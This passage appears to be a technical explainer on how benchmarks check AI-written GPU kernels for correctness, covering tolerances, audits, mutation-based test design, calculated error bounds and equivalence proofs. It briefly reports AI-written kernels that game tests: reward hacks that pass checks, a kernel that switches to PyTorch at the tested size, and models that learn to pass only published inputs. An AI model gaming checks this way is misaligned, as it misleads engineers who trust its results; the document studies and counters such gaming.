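Most of the failures are for reasons other than wrong answers. For example, a program that calls NVIDIA's library for a matrix multiplication fails the audit even if its results are correct, because the audit requires a custom kernel. Li and colleagues say the original prompts did not generally impose this rule. It makes sense for measuring how well a model writes kernels, but it doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants fast, correct code.

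The wrong-output column is more relevant to correctness tests. Validators with a tolerance of 0.01 accepted wrong output about twice as often as the two stricter ones. Tightening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 made almost no difference. Robust-kbench, which uses the tightest tolerance, also rejected the most kernels that the audit had passed, 21 of 172 (12.2%). KernelGYM had the lowest false-reject rate of the six validators, with 9 (5.2%). Some of the six validators' false rejections happened only because a validator couldn't run the kernel.

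Li and colleagues had people review 120 of the cases without seeing the audit's verdicts. The audit rejected about 96% of the kernels that the reviewers considered defective, but also about 37% of those they considered clean. Part of the disagreement arose because the reviewers accepted library calls that a program openly declared, while the audit did not. The reviewers weren't always sure, and a third person had to settle 29 of the cases.

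### Why the rates differ

| Measurement | Rate | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that KernelBench's check misses (Du and colleagues) | 16.9% | The check has known blind spots, and other tests can use the same faults |
| Accepted Triton kernels that fail any of ten checks (Shah and Shrestha) | 62.1% | Most of them don't match PyTorch in every respect tested |
| The same kernels, counting only failures that need no tolerance | 39.5% | Many would hide a NaN from an engineer |
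| The same kernels, without the NaN check | 8.7% | Some crash, reuse memory or vary between runs |
| Accepted CUDA kernels that fail on an fp32 input (*KernelMutate*) | 24.8% | Up to a quarter differ from PyTorch on unusual inputs |
| Accepted CUDA kernels with wrong output (*KernelAudit*) | 4.0% to 10.1% | Some are wrong even on mostly ordinary inputs |

The planted-fault rate is a share of faulty kernels, while the other rates are shares of accepted kernels. The researchers also chose which faults to plant through their rewriting rules, whereas any faults in the accepted kernels are mistakes that the models made and the original test missed.

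The other rates differ mostly because the studies require different things of a kernel. A kernel that works only in fp32, at one shape and on finite numbers could pass KernelAudit's output check but fail Shah and Shrestha's audit. The rates also depend on the test inputs. KernelAudit's tests for wrong output in accepted kernels mostly used new inputs from the task's own generator, so they would seldom expose a fault that appears only with unusual values. *KernelMutate* deliberately tested such values and found more failures.

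Error rates measured in Sakana AI's archive depend heavily on the method. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 accepted kernels on varied inputs and found wrong values in one. *KernelMutate* reports fp32 failures in 24 of 71. It took one kernel from each task, while Shah and Shrestha took the first entries in the archive. It also applied a fixed tolerance of 0.0001 even to extreme inputs, where correct kernels can differ by more than that.

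The most relevant figures for an engineer who feeds a kernel ordinary finite data at the tested shape are KernelAudit's 4% to 10% and the 4.5% from *KernelMutate*'s milder experiment. If the kernel is meant as a general replacement for a PyTorch module, the higher rates are more relevant. All of these kernels come from collections built in 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or different ones. None of these studies tested a random sample of accepted kernels from a current model.

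## What accepted errors do in running models

A kernel whose output is slightly wrong may do no harm, because neural networks tolerate some noise. Engineers routinely run language models with weights rounded to 8 or even 4 bits. The rounding changes the weights far more than reordering an fp32 sum changes an output, and the models still work. By this argument, an error small enough to pass the test does no harm.

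The argument is reasonable for small, random errors, but passing a test doesn't mean that a kernel's errors will be small on a model's own data. KernelBench's softmax task accepts a kernel that returns only zeros because every correct output on the test inputs is tiny. In an attention layer, softmax determines how much weight each earlier word gets, and one word may get 0.9. The all-zero kernel is wrong by 0.9 for that word, and the layer passes on no information about the text.

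Engineers who approximate on purpose can also measure how the approximation affects the model. The 2026 paper *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, for example, evaluates language models with altered attention and separately checks the fast kernels against an error bound. KernelBench checks only the kernel, so it doesn't measure the effect on a model.

### Published kernels in 13 models

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, installed 1,160 published kernels from CUDA-L1 and the KernelBench leaderboard in 13 real models. They used three number formats and ran 2,739 evaluations:

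| Result of the replacement | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No output changed | about 1,225 | 44.72% |
| At least one output changed | about 1,514 | 55.28% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 50% (included in the row above) | 11 | 0.4% |

Accuracy usually changed little. In the worst case, Google's Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model probably stopped giving recognizable answers to most questions.

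An accuracy test would reveal such a collapse immediately, but the kernel-level tests had not distinguished the 11 cases from the rest. If each replaced kernel had an independent 0.4% chance of causing a collapse, a model with ten replaced kernels would have about a 4% chance of collapsing.

A tighter tolerance might not have prevented these collapses, because some of the kernels may work only at the tested shape or in fp32, while the model uses a different shape or precision.

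### What a changed output means

The 55.28% figure is a weak measure of harm, because an evaluation counts even if only one output changes. A kernel with a 0.08% chance of changing each answer has a 55% chance of changing at least one in a set of 1,000 questions.

Correct kernels can change a model's outputs too. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit, and greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. If the top two logits are 12.40 and 12.39, a small rounding difference can swap their order, and the rest of the text continues from a different token. Long answers contain more of these near-ties than one-letter answers.

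Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that greedy decoding gives varying results even on a user's own hardware with common serving programs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs. Engineers who move a model to a newer chip already accept some such changes. Finding out how much of the 55.28% comes from faults would require comparing it with the rate for correct kernels that only add in a different order.

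A stable accuracy score doesn't show that the answers stayed the same. Suppose replacement code changes 40 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, with either direction equally likely. The score typically changes by only about six answers, or 0.6 percentage points, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. The changed answers may be acceptable in a chatbot, but not to a user who needs to reproduce a particular answer.

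### The same error in two places

Wang and colleagues also ran 6,928 evaluations in which they added controlled errors to chosen operations, to separate the effect of an error's size from the effect of its location. When they tested Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in fp16, errors in post_attention_rmsnorm changed the output for 73.6% of inputs, while errors of the same magnitude in lm_head changed no outputs.

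The difference probably comes from what happens after each operation. The lm_head operation is the model's final matrix multiplication and produces the logits, so a small error there changes the answer only if the top two logits are almost tied. The normalization rescales the result of an attention layer, so an error in it passes through later layers, which can magnify it. If the error is measured in absolute terms, it may also be a larger fraction of a normalized value than of a logit.

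*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) estimates how ordinary rounding reaches the logits. Let h be the vector of d numbers that the model passes from layer to layer, ‖h‖ its length, and ε the relative rounding error of the number format. Each of L layers computes an update of size α‖h‖ and adds it to h. If rounding affects only the updates, the layers together contribute an error of at most

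L × α × ε × ‖h‖

Only about 1/√d of this error reaches any one logit, if its direction is random. The paper puts lm_head's own rounding error at about ε‖h‖. While the model reads a prompt of T tokens, each attention layer also sums over all of them, which multiplies the layers' error by about √T. The ratio of the two contributions is therefore roughly

(error from the layers) / (error from lm_head) ≈ L × α × √T / √d

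For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the ratio reaches 1 at about 850 tokens. With a single token, the formula gives lm_head a contribution about 29 times that of all the layers.

This need not conflict with the Gemma result, because the formula compares the errors that rounding produces naturally, while Wang and colleagues added equal errors in both places. The formula also assumes that later layers don't magnify earlier errors. It probably overstates lm_head's error on most GPUs, because it assumes the hardware rounds the running total to the short format at every step, whereas matrix units normally keep that total in fp32. Keeping the total in fp32 would reduce lm_head's error by a factor of about √d, or 45 for TinyLlama, and the layers would then contribute slightly more error than lm_head even for one token.

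### Why one tolerance can't fit every use

A benchmark that uses one tolerance for all operations would either reject lm_head kernels whose errors change nothing or allow errors in Gemma's normalization that change most answers, depending on how strict the limit is.

Setting a separate tolerance for each operation solves only part of this problem. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, derives such tolerances from errors measured in many earlier GPU runs, which is better than copying the same number from test to test. But the measurements show how accurately GPUs compute an operation, and a model may need more accuracy than that or much less.

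Wang and colleagues found that the effect of an error also depends on the number format and the dataset. The developer of a general-purpose kernel usually doesn't know which model will use it or for what task, but an engineer who installs it does, and can compare the whole model's outputs before and after the change.

### Kernels extracted from production models

NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench is closer to real use than KernelBench. Lin and colleagues extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 models and selected 235 of them as problems, most with about 16 test sizes. The harness rejects all-zero outputs when the reference output is nontrivial, so it would catch the softmax kernel that returns zeros.

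The harness still runs each piece alone, on generated inputs, so an error never reaches the rest of the model during testing. Its comparison uses two tolerances and a matched ratio. If this ratio is the share of elements that must agree, any value below 1 lets a kernel pass with a few elements badly wrong.

The coding company Cursor used a team of AI agents to write kernels for all 235 problems and tried one, an attention kernel, in a serving program. Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that the new kernel made Llama 3.1 8B produce its first token 3% faster. They don't report comparing the model's answers with and without it.

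Even the 3% is slightly higher than expected from the other reported numbers. The operation takes 2% to 5% of the time needed to process a prompt, and the new kernel is 1.84 times as fast on average, so it would save at most 2.3% of that time. The kernel may have been faster than average at the sizes the server used, or the difference may be timing noise.

A competitor, doubleAI, later ran its own system on the same problems and beat Cursor's on nearly all of them. In *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), it attributes the largest of the few gaps in Cursor's favor to reward hacks in Cursor's kernels. This is weak evidence of failures in production, because doubleAI has an interest in the comparison and a reward hack may affect only the measured time.

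### What the speed is worth

Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how much faster the whole model becomes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this for transformers, the networks behind most language models, and for recommendation systems:

| | Transformers | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of running time that generated kernels could affect | 14% to 20% | 58.2% |
| Tasks on which a generated kernel beat PyTorch | 22 of 56 | 5 of 12 |
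| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.235x | 1.552x |
| Projected gain for the whole model | about 1% | 8.63% |

NVIDIA's matrix library and FlashAttention take up the rest of a transformer's time, and their share grows with the size of the model.

The projection for recommendation systems is the share of running time multiplied by the success rate and the time saved per success. This assumes the time is spread evenly over the tasks, but most of it goes to a single kernel, which looks up stored vectors. The gain could be around 20% if that kernel is among the five successes, or close to zero if it isn't.

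A 1% gain can still save a large service substantial money, and such a service has the resources to test the whole model first. For a small team running a transformer, the same gain hardly justifies installing a kernel that has passed only a loose test. Faster kernels can also need more memory. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that 28% of the best model's kernels raise peak GPU memory use, which could crash a running model that already uses nearly all of the GPU's memory.

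### Errors during training

When a model is only answering questions, replacing a faulty kernel restores its original behavior. In training, a kernel's errors can become part of the model. Each step computes a gradient g, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and updates the weight w by a small multiple η of it:

w ← w − ηg

If a kernel adds the same error b to the gradient at every step, the error alone shifts the weight by nηb after n steps, where η is the learning rate. Random errors of the same size partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as √n. After 10,000 steps, the consistent error has shifted the weight 10,000 times as far as it would in one step, compared with about 100 times for random errors.

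Training can undo some of this shift, because later gradients respond to the changed weights. But it can't remove the consistent error b, since the weights settle where the true gradient plus b is zero. The argument from noise tolerance is therefore much stronger for random rounding errors, which are usually small compared with the randomness from the choice of training examples at each step.

A hidden NaN is more dangerous in training. Programs that train in fp16 usually multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow to infinity or become NaN. If the program finds these values, it skips the update and lowers the factor. A kernel that replaces NaN with 0 can hide the overflow from this check, so the program applies an update with part of the gradient information missing. By the time an engineer notices that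 the model is learning badly, many saved copies of it may be damaged.

There is much less evidence about training than about inference. Wang and colleagues measured only inference, and just 46 of SOL-ExecBench's 235 problems involve computing gradients. Shah and Shrestha checked their own gradient kernel against double-precision results and trained five related types of model with it, so a carefully checked kernel can work in training. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also trained networks with AI-written kernels, but its failure rate doesn't separate wrong results from other failures.

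## Building stronger tests

Researchers have tried to strengthen correctness tests by choosing inputs that expose known faults and by basing the tolerance on measured or calculated rounding errors. They have also added checks that need no tolerance.

### Choosing the inputs that catch the most faults

The mutation analysis by Du and colleagues produced a large table showing which test inputs expose which mutants. They used it to design a small test suite for each KernelBench task. The goal is to find the fewest inputs that together expose every mutant that at least one input in the table exposes, which is a set cover problem. They solved it greedily, first picking the input that exposes the most mutants, then repeatedly picking the one that exposes the most of those remaining.

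Suppose a kernel should return the largest number in each long row. A small version of the table might look like this:

| Fault | Random numbers from 0 to 1 | Only negative numbers | Largest number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the smallest number | caught | caught | caught |
| Starts from 0 instead of minus infinity | missed | caught | missed |
| Skips the last number | missed | missed | caught |

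The greedy method starts with one of the last two inputs, since each catches two faults, and then adds the other. Together they catch all three faults, while a hundred arrays of the first kind would probably still catch only one.

After discarding inputs that make correct kernels fail, Du and colleagues measured how many mutants the chosen inputs catch:

| Inputs per task | All mutants with a witness | Mutants not used to choose the inputs |
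|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 5 random (the official check) | 83.1% | 82.9% |

A single chosen input catches more faults than five random ones. The 100% means little, because a mutant counts only if some known input exposes it, so enough inputs will always catch every mutant. The last column is more informative because its inputs were chosen using half of each task's mutants and tested on the other half. But both halves come from the same kernels and rewriting rules, so the result doesn't show how well the inputs catch other kinds of fault.

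For 86 of 152 tasks, one dense random input and one targeted input were enough to catch every mutant. The random input exposes most arithmetic and indexing mistakes. The targeted input makes a particular mistake have a larger effect on the output. For example, one pooling task averages 121 numbers at a time. If a kernel leaves out the last number and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the average falls by about 0.004, well within a tolerance of 0.01. If the targeted input sets the last number to 100, the correct average is about 1.32 and the faulty kernel returns about 0.50.

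Li and colleagues provide independent evidence from 838 published kernels. They found failures in 179 of them with 32 random inputs, in 289 with 32 inputs drawn from eight distributions, and in 309 with boundary values such as zeros and extreme magnitudes. The boundary-value tests also rejected some supposedly correct kernels, so the 289 figure is easier to trust than the 309. Testing 1,000 kernels took about 25 hours of GPU time with five random inputs and 112 hours with the eight distributions.

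Testing time matters when an AI system tests hundreds of kernels in a night. *AutoKernel* saves time by starting with one small input, which takes under a second and catches the crudest errors. Later stages test softmax on rows of large identical numbers and normalization on rows with almost no variation. The full check takes about 30 seconds of each 90-second round, which leaves time for 300 to 400 rounds overnight. The paper doesn't measure how many faults these stages catch.

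### Scoring earlier fixes

Researchers can also use a common set of mutants to compare tests that others have proposed. Du and colleagues scored two of these tests on 8,215 mutants from 235 tasks.

KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more mutants than the official check. Its tighter tolerance accounted for 4.5 points and its hidden inputs for the other 4. The hidden inputs have the same shapes as the official ones, so if the array divides evenly into blocks, they can't expose a fault in the code that handles leftover elements.

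Du and colleagues rebuilt a fuzzer from Sarkar's description. It caught 86.2% of the mutants but also produced 107 false rejects, so a benchmark that used it would fail correct submissions. The result is weak evidence about fuzzing in general, because Du and colleagues describe only the magnitudes of their fuzzer's inputs, whereas Sarkar's method relies heavily on awkward array sizes.

Among the mutants from single operations and short sequences, the chosen inputs caught 643 that the official check and both alternatives missed. This comparison is biased toward the chosen inputs. A language model wrote many of the candidate inputs, and these were the only inputs known to expose 431 mutants. Without them, those mutants would not have counted against any test.

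### What a test-writing model needs to know

Du and colleagues also tested how much information about likely faults a language model needs to write good test inputs. They took 1,154 mutants that had passed the official inputs, drawn from 30 tasks, and varied the information they gave GPT-5.6 Sol. A random fuzzer served as the baseline.

| What the test writer knew | Mutants exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random fuzzing) | 21.6% |
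| That the existing tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| Which kinds of fault the tests miss, and how large inputs can safely be | 61.0% |
| The exact code changes in ten mutants | 57.3% |

The researchers conclude that describing the kinds of fault to the model helps more than showing it actual faults, because it fits its inputs too closely to examples. The evidence for this is weak. In the third condition, they combined more sets of inputs per task than in the other two model conditions, where the model had one attempt. They acknowledge that this inflates the 61.0% but say the ranking would be the same without it. The extra attempts could easily explain a lead of less than four points over the last row.

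The model's input sets still need to be checked. In the third condition, 6% of them made the correct kernel fail, always because the values were too harsh.

Li and colleagues tested whether knowing the kind of fault helps a tester choose among existing inputs. They compared rankings made for each kind of fault with one general ranking, using only inputs whose results they already had. If the tester could try one input, the specific rankings exposed 28 of 73 mutants and the general one exposed 8. With two inputs, the general ranking exposed 47 and the specific rankings 45. A tester doesn't know what is wrong with a new kernel, but a short general list may work nearly as well as one made for the specific fault.

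### Calibrating the tolerance on correct kernels

Better inputs don't help if the tolerance is too loose to catch the errors they trigger. Sarkar sets a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. To do this, Sarkar runs a correct kernel on many inputs and records the largest error in each run, compared with a double-precision result. The tolerance is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

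The new tolerances are much tighter than the hand-picked ones they replace:

| Operation | Hand-picked tolerance | Calibrated tolerance | Times tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, fp16 | 0.05 | 0.000023 | 2,184 |
| Softmax, fp16 | 0.02 | 0.000023 | 874 |
| Matrix multiplication, fp32 | 0.05 | 0.00092 | 55 |
| Layer normalization, fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 7 |

In tests on seven faulty kernels, the calibrated tolerances caught the fault in 82.4% of 2,467 runs, up from 73.2%. They also rejected correct kernels in 20 of 1,882 runs, whereas the old tolerances rejected none.

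The improvement is small compared with the change in tolerance because most of the faults were already large enough to catch. Other runs can't expose the fault at any tolerance. For example, a softmax with the wrong padding value still gives correct output when each row fills its block. For one softmax with this fault, the share of runs caught rose from 28% to 66% in fp16 but stayed at 61% in fp32.

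The calibrated tolerances may not work for outputs of a different magnitude. Near 0.5, neighbouring fp16 numbers are up to 0.0005 apart, more than 20 times the calibrated tolerance for attention. A correct kernel that returns the neighbouring number would fail. Sarkar acknowledges that a tolerance that grows with the output's magnitude would probably work better.

Sarkar also set and tested the tolerances on the same runs, all from one type of GPU. *Beyond atol and rtol* applied the same 95% rule to other kernels, and on later runs the rule rejected 31% to 41% of correct runs from three kernel libraries. This was a harder test, because the calibration used only simple random inputs at one shape. But developers face the same problem when they set a tolerance before knowing what inputs a kernel will receive.

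Shah and Shrestha point out that calibration also needs a kernel already known to be correct, and a new fused operation may not have one.

### Calculating the rounding error of a sum

A tester can avoid that requirement by calculating how much rounding error to expect. Let u be the largest relative error from one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. If a kernel adds n numbers one after another, the first number passes through n − 1 additions, and each addition can introduce a relative error of up to u. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way. The total error is then at most about

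n × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

In practice, some roundings go up and others go down, so they partly cancel. If they average zero, their combined effect grows like a random walk, in proportion to √n:

λ × √n × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The factor λ determines how often a correct kernel may exceed the limit. *Beyond atol and rtol* builds on a result by the mathematicians Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary, which puts that probability at no more than about 2n × e^(−λ²/2).

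For n = 4,096 in fp32, the worst-case factor nu is 2⁻¹², or 0.00024, while √n × u is only 0.0000038. Setting λ to 6.8 limits false rejects to about one in a million and gives a factor of 0.000026, about a ninth of the worst case. This is close to the factor of 0.00003 that Shah and Shrestha use at the same length. If the numbers are random values between 0 and 1, they add up to about 2,048, and the allowed errors are:

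| Limit | Allowed error in a sum of about 2,048 |
|---|---|
| Calculated, one false reject in a million | 0.05 |
| Later KernelBench tolerance for fp32 | 0.2 |
| Calculated, worst case | 0.5 |
| Original KernelBench tolerance | 20 |

The calculated limit depends on the length of the sum. For the million-product sums in Martínez and Sorensen's textbook matrix-vector kernel, the one-in-a-million limit is about 0.046%, so the kernel's relative error of 0.02% would pass. A TF32 matrix kernel would fail because its estimated error of 0.065% exceeds even the worst-case limit for 4,096 products in fp32.

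Both formulas add the absolute values of the numbers, so, unlike an ordinary relative tolerance, the limit doesn't shrink when positive and negative terms cancel.

### From one sum to a whole kernel

A real kernel also multiplies, divides, takes exponentials and stores intermediate results. *Beyond atol and rtol* extends the calculation to these steps with a tool called numoracle. The tester supplies a reference and a precision plan, and numoracle runs the reference in double precision on the test input. For each value, it also tracks how far a correct kernel's result could be from the double-precision one.

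Each operation updates this error limit. Rounding a value adds an error of at most u times the value's size. Multiplying by 10 makes an existing error ten times as large. An exponential scales the error by the slope of its curve and adds the inaccuracy of the GPU's exponential function. At the end, every output element has its own permitted range, which is narrow where the calculation is stable and wide where it magnifies errors.

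The tool has to track which errors have the same source. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3/512 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it, and adds the products. Rounding makes the number 1/512 too large, and every product contains that same error, so the total is 8 too large. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject this correct kernel. numoracle accounts for the shared source and allows an error of 17.1.

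A second check applies when the kernel stores its output in a short format such as bf16. Suppose the value before storage is 1.904. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, and correct rounding gives the upper one. A kernel that cuts off the extra bits returns the lower one, an error of about 0.0056. The range check alone would miss this error because it allows about 0.0074 here for one bf16 rounding. The second check determines which stored numbers correct rounding could have produced and rejects 1.8984. In the paper's experiments, this check exposed faults on more inputs than the range check, although the range check also caught each faulty kernel on at least one input.

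### How well the calculated ranges work

*Beyond atol and rtol* tested numoracle on 13 operations from the Liger, Unsloth and vLLM libraries, using 124 planted faults such as an extra rounding or a running total in a shorter format. It caught 116 of them on the newer of two GPUs. Four simpler ways of setting a tolerance caught between 59 and 83:

| Method | Planted faults caught | Correct runs rejected |
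|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 of 124 | 0 of 3,600 |
| AMD's proposed formula, based on formats and sum length | 83 of 124 | 646 of 3,600 |
| Both tolerances at 0.01 | 76 of 124 | 208 of 3,600 |
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 59 of 124 | 1,210 of 3,600 |

Many of the simpler methods' false rejects come from the low-precision PyTorch reference and not from the tolerance itself.

The tool also gave no false rejects in 33,960 runs on each GPU. Of these, 3,960 used the original kernels, including runs on difficult normalization inputs, and 30,000 used harmless variants, such as ones with different block sizes. Many runs share the same inputs and kernels, so this is weaker evidence than 33,960 independent trials would be. During development, one precision plan mislabeled a bf16 product as fp32, which caused false rejects until an audit found it.

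A separate experiment in the paper tested numoracle on code from before and after nine past changes to these libraries. numoracle detected a fault in eight of the old versions and accepted all eight corrected ones. The ninth change, to Liger's GEGLU, did not fix an accuracy fault. One of the eight bugs stored an intermediate result in a format with too few bits. numoracle detected it on 128 of 200 inputs. A tolerance tuned in advance against a PyTorch reference detected it on one input and rejected the corrected kernel on 101.

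These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Rounding errors average zero.** This is plausible for random inputs, but an array of identical numbers can produce the same error at every step. numoracle has a worst-case mode that drops the assumption. It caught as many of the planted faults, but on fewer inputs.
- **The GPU's functions and matrix units are as accurate as the tool expects.** A calibration of under a minute measures them on each GPU. It found that the matrix units on both GPUs err toward zero when adding, which the tool treats as a worst-case error. A sample of measurements can't prove that the hardware never does worse.
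- **No value overflows.** If the tool can't rule this out, it gives no verdict. This happened in 634 of about 17,000 calls with unusual inputs.
- **The precision plan is right.** If it is too strict, correct kernels fail, and if it is too loose, faulty ones pass.

The last assumption is the main obstacle to using the method on KernelBench, whose tasks don't state the precision of the arithmetic. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether TF32 is acceptable. Once that is decided, writing the plan down takes little work, since the Liger references took 10 to 29 lines each. Preparing the reference and checking the output typically takes about 21 milliseconds, which is far longer than the kernel takes but short compared with AutoKernel's 30-second check. The experiment covered existing library kernels, so it doesn't show how well numoracle works on AI-written ones.

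Even accurate error limits miss faults that the test inputs don't expose. Three of the eight faults that numoracle missed involve a small constant that normalization kernels add to avoid dividing by zero. Adding it in the wrong place changes the output for an ordinary row by about one part in a million, which is less than the permitted rounding error. On rows close to zero, the same mistake changes the output by orders of magnitude, and numoracle caught all three faults when tested on such rows.

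### Checks that need no tolerance

Some properties are either true or false, so nobody has to decide how much error to allow. Shah and Shrestha check several of them.

One check runs a kernel five times on the same input and compares the outputs byte for byte. A difference shows that the result depends on something other than the input, such as timing or data left in memory. Identical outputs don't show that the answer is right, because a kernel can make the same mistake every time. They are also weak evidence against a rare race condition, which five runs will usually miss.

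The researchers' check on NaNs and infinities catches a kernel that hides a NaN, but it doesn't test the accuracy of ordinary numbers. Positions where the kernel and reference both return NaN don't count against the kernel, and they skip inputs that the reference can't process.

Tests can also check for aliasing, which here means two results share the same memory. A tester can keep one output, call the kernel again with a different input, and see whether the first output changed. The ordinary comparison misses this fault if it is run on each output before the next call. Shah and Shrestha found the fault in 25 of their 2,638 accepted kernels. The check doesn't catch a kernel that overwrites memory belonging to another program.

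With suitable inputs, a test can require an exact match even for sums. If a kernel adds 4,096 whole numbers between 0 and 100, every partial total is a whole number no greater than 409,600, which fp32 stores exactly, so every correct order of addition gives the same bits. A kernel that skips a nonzero number fails the test, as does one whose fp16 running total has to round. But this input can't expose TF32 multiplication, because TF32 also represents such small whole numbers exactly.

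Shah and Shrestha tested their verifier on 19 deliberately broken kernels, including one that returned its input and one that cached an answer, and it rejected them all. They argue that adding a few checks that need no tolerance would catch most of the faulty kernels that ordinary tests pass. Of the 1,487 kernels that passed the ordinary test but failed theirs, 958 (64%) failed such a check, in most cases probably the one on NaNs and infinities.

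### Faults that stronger tests still miss

A test's score depends on the faults its designers thought of. The 124 faults used to test numoracle come from seven kinds of edit, none of which removes a barrier, so its score of 116 doesn't measure how well it catches data races. Du and colleagues do plant such faults. Because the two scores are based on different kinds of faults, comparing their 98.0% with numoracle's 94% can't show which test is better.

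No sample of inputs can rule out a hidden trigger. Suppose a kernel works correctly unless the first two fp32 numbers have particular bit patterns. Even a tester who drew every bit at random would need about 18 billion billion attempts on average to hit that combination. Targeted inputs don't help unless the tester knows what to target. A model is unlikely to write such a trigger by accident, but ordinary code often takes different paths for different inputs. Li and colleagues describe a normalization program from CUDA-L1 that switches to PyTorch at the tested size, so the test never runs its custom kernel. Recording which parts of the code ran would reveal this, but would not show that the parts that ran are correct for every input.

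Publishing a test suite also lets developers and models optimize for its specific tests. Du and colleagues released their mutants and inputs, which lets others check and reuse them. If a developer then trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests on the same two inputs, the model learns to pass on those inputs. Drawing new values of the same kinds for each test makes memorization harder. Keeping some tests private also helps, although outsiders can't then check whether those tests are fair.

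Optimization can exploit the remaining gaps even if nobody copies the tests. The two-input suites missed 5.2% of the mutants that the researchers had not used to choose the suites. If a search produced 100 faulty kernels and the suite missed the same share, about five would pass, and the search would keep any that ran faster than the correct ones.

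## Proving equivalence for every input

Even well-chosen tests leave most possible inputs untried. A proof can cover every input, but only for certain kinds of program and under a stated definition of equality.

### Why no general procedure exists

No checker can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Such a checker could also determine whether any given program P eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It would compare a program that runs P and then returns 0 with one that returns 0 immediately. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P stops.

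This argument relies on programs that might run forever. Most GPU kernels always finish, because their loops run a fixed number of times once the input shape is set. Each output is then a finite formula in the inputs, so a checker can compare two kernels by comparing their formulas. A checker can also avoid the impossibility by giving no verdict on programs it can't handle.

### Trying every input

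When an operation handles each number separately, a test can try every possible input. There are 65,536 in fp16 and about 4.3 billion in fp32, which an NVIDIA H200 can read and write in about 7 milliseconds. Such a test would catch the hardshrink kernel that is wrong only at exactly 0.5. It would not cover faults that depend on a number's position in the array, such as a mistake in the last block.

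Exhaustive testing is already impractical for two fp32 inputs, whose 2⁶⁴ combinations would take over a year to test at the same speed. A row of four fp32 numbers has 2¹²⁸ combinations.

Even with unlimited computing time, testing wouldn't expose every fault. Of 82 bugs in production kernels, Vu and Tan counted 47 that an ordinary comparison would catch if it tried every possible input array. Of the other 35, 11 depend on conditions such as leftover memory contents, 13 involve reads or writes outside an array, 6 change the output by less than the tolerance, 4 are data races, and 1 overwrites unused padding.

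### One random test for a polynomial

For some programs, a single random test is nearly conclusive. Matrix multiplication uses only addition and multiplication, so each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Two different polynomials can agree at only a small share of points. In one variable, for example, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. Let f be a nonzero polynomial whose total degree is d, meaning that no term multiplies more than d variables together, counting repeats. Choose each input r independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then

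probability that f(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = 0 ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the size of the set. To compare two programs, a tester takes f to be the difference between their outputs. If the programs are equivalent, f is zero everywhere. If not, a random input will probably expose the difference.

The lemma needs exact arithmetic, which integers modulo a prime p provide and floating-point numbers don't. After each operation, the program keeps only the remainder from dividing by p, so nothing is rounded and the order of addition doesn't matter.

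In KernelBench's matrix-vector task, a kernel that skips one of the million or so products in an output changes the result by less than 1, while even the tighter tolerance allows a difference of about 26. If a tester instead runs the same steps modulo the prime 2,147,483,647, with inputs drawn from the whole range, the correct and faulty outputs differ by the skipped product ab, which has degree 2. By the lemma, the chance of missing the fault is at most 2 in 2,147,483,647, or less than one in a billion.

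To get this guarantee, the tester has to run a version of the program that follows the same steps in modular arithmetic. Running the finished kernel can't provide it, because the kernel's instructions do floating-point arithmetic.

### How Mirage checks tensor programs

Many tensor programs, including softmax, also use division and exponentials. *Mirage* (2024) presents an optimizer that searches for faster ways to arrange such programs and checks candidates with random tests in modular arithmetic. Division still works in modular arithmetic. For example, dividing by 3 modulo 7 means multiplying by 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

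The exponential needs a substitute that keeps the rule eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. Mirage uses a second prime q that divides p − 1 and picks a random number ω whose qth power is 1 modulo p. It then replaces eˣ with ωˣ and calculates the exponent modulo q.

For example, let p = 7, q = 3 and ω = 2, since 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. If a and b are both 2, then ω² × ω² = 4 × 4 = 16, which is 2 modulo 7. Adding the exponents gives 4, which is 1 modulo 3, and ω¹ is also 2, so the rule holds.

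Each input is therefore a pair of remainders, one modulo p for ordinary arithmetic and one modulo q for exponents. Taking an exponential produces only the remainder modulo p, so the method allows at most one exponential on any path from an input to an output. For example, it can check a softmax but not a softmax of a softmax.

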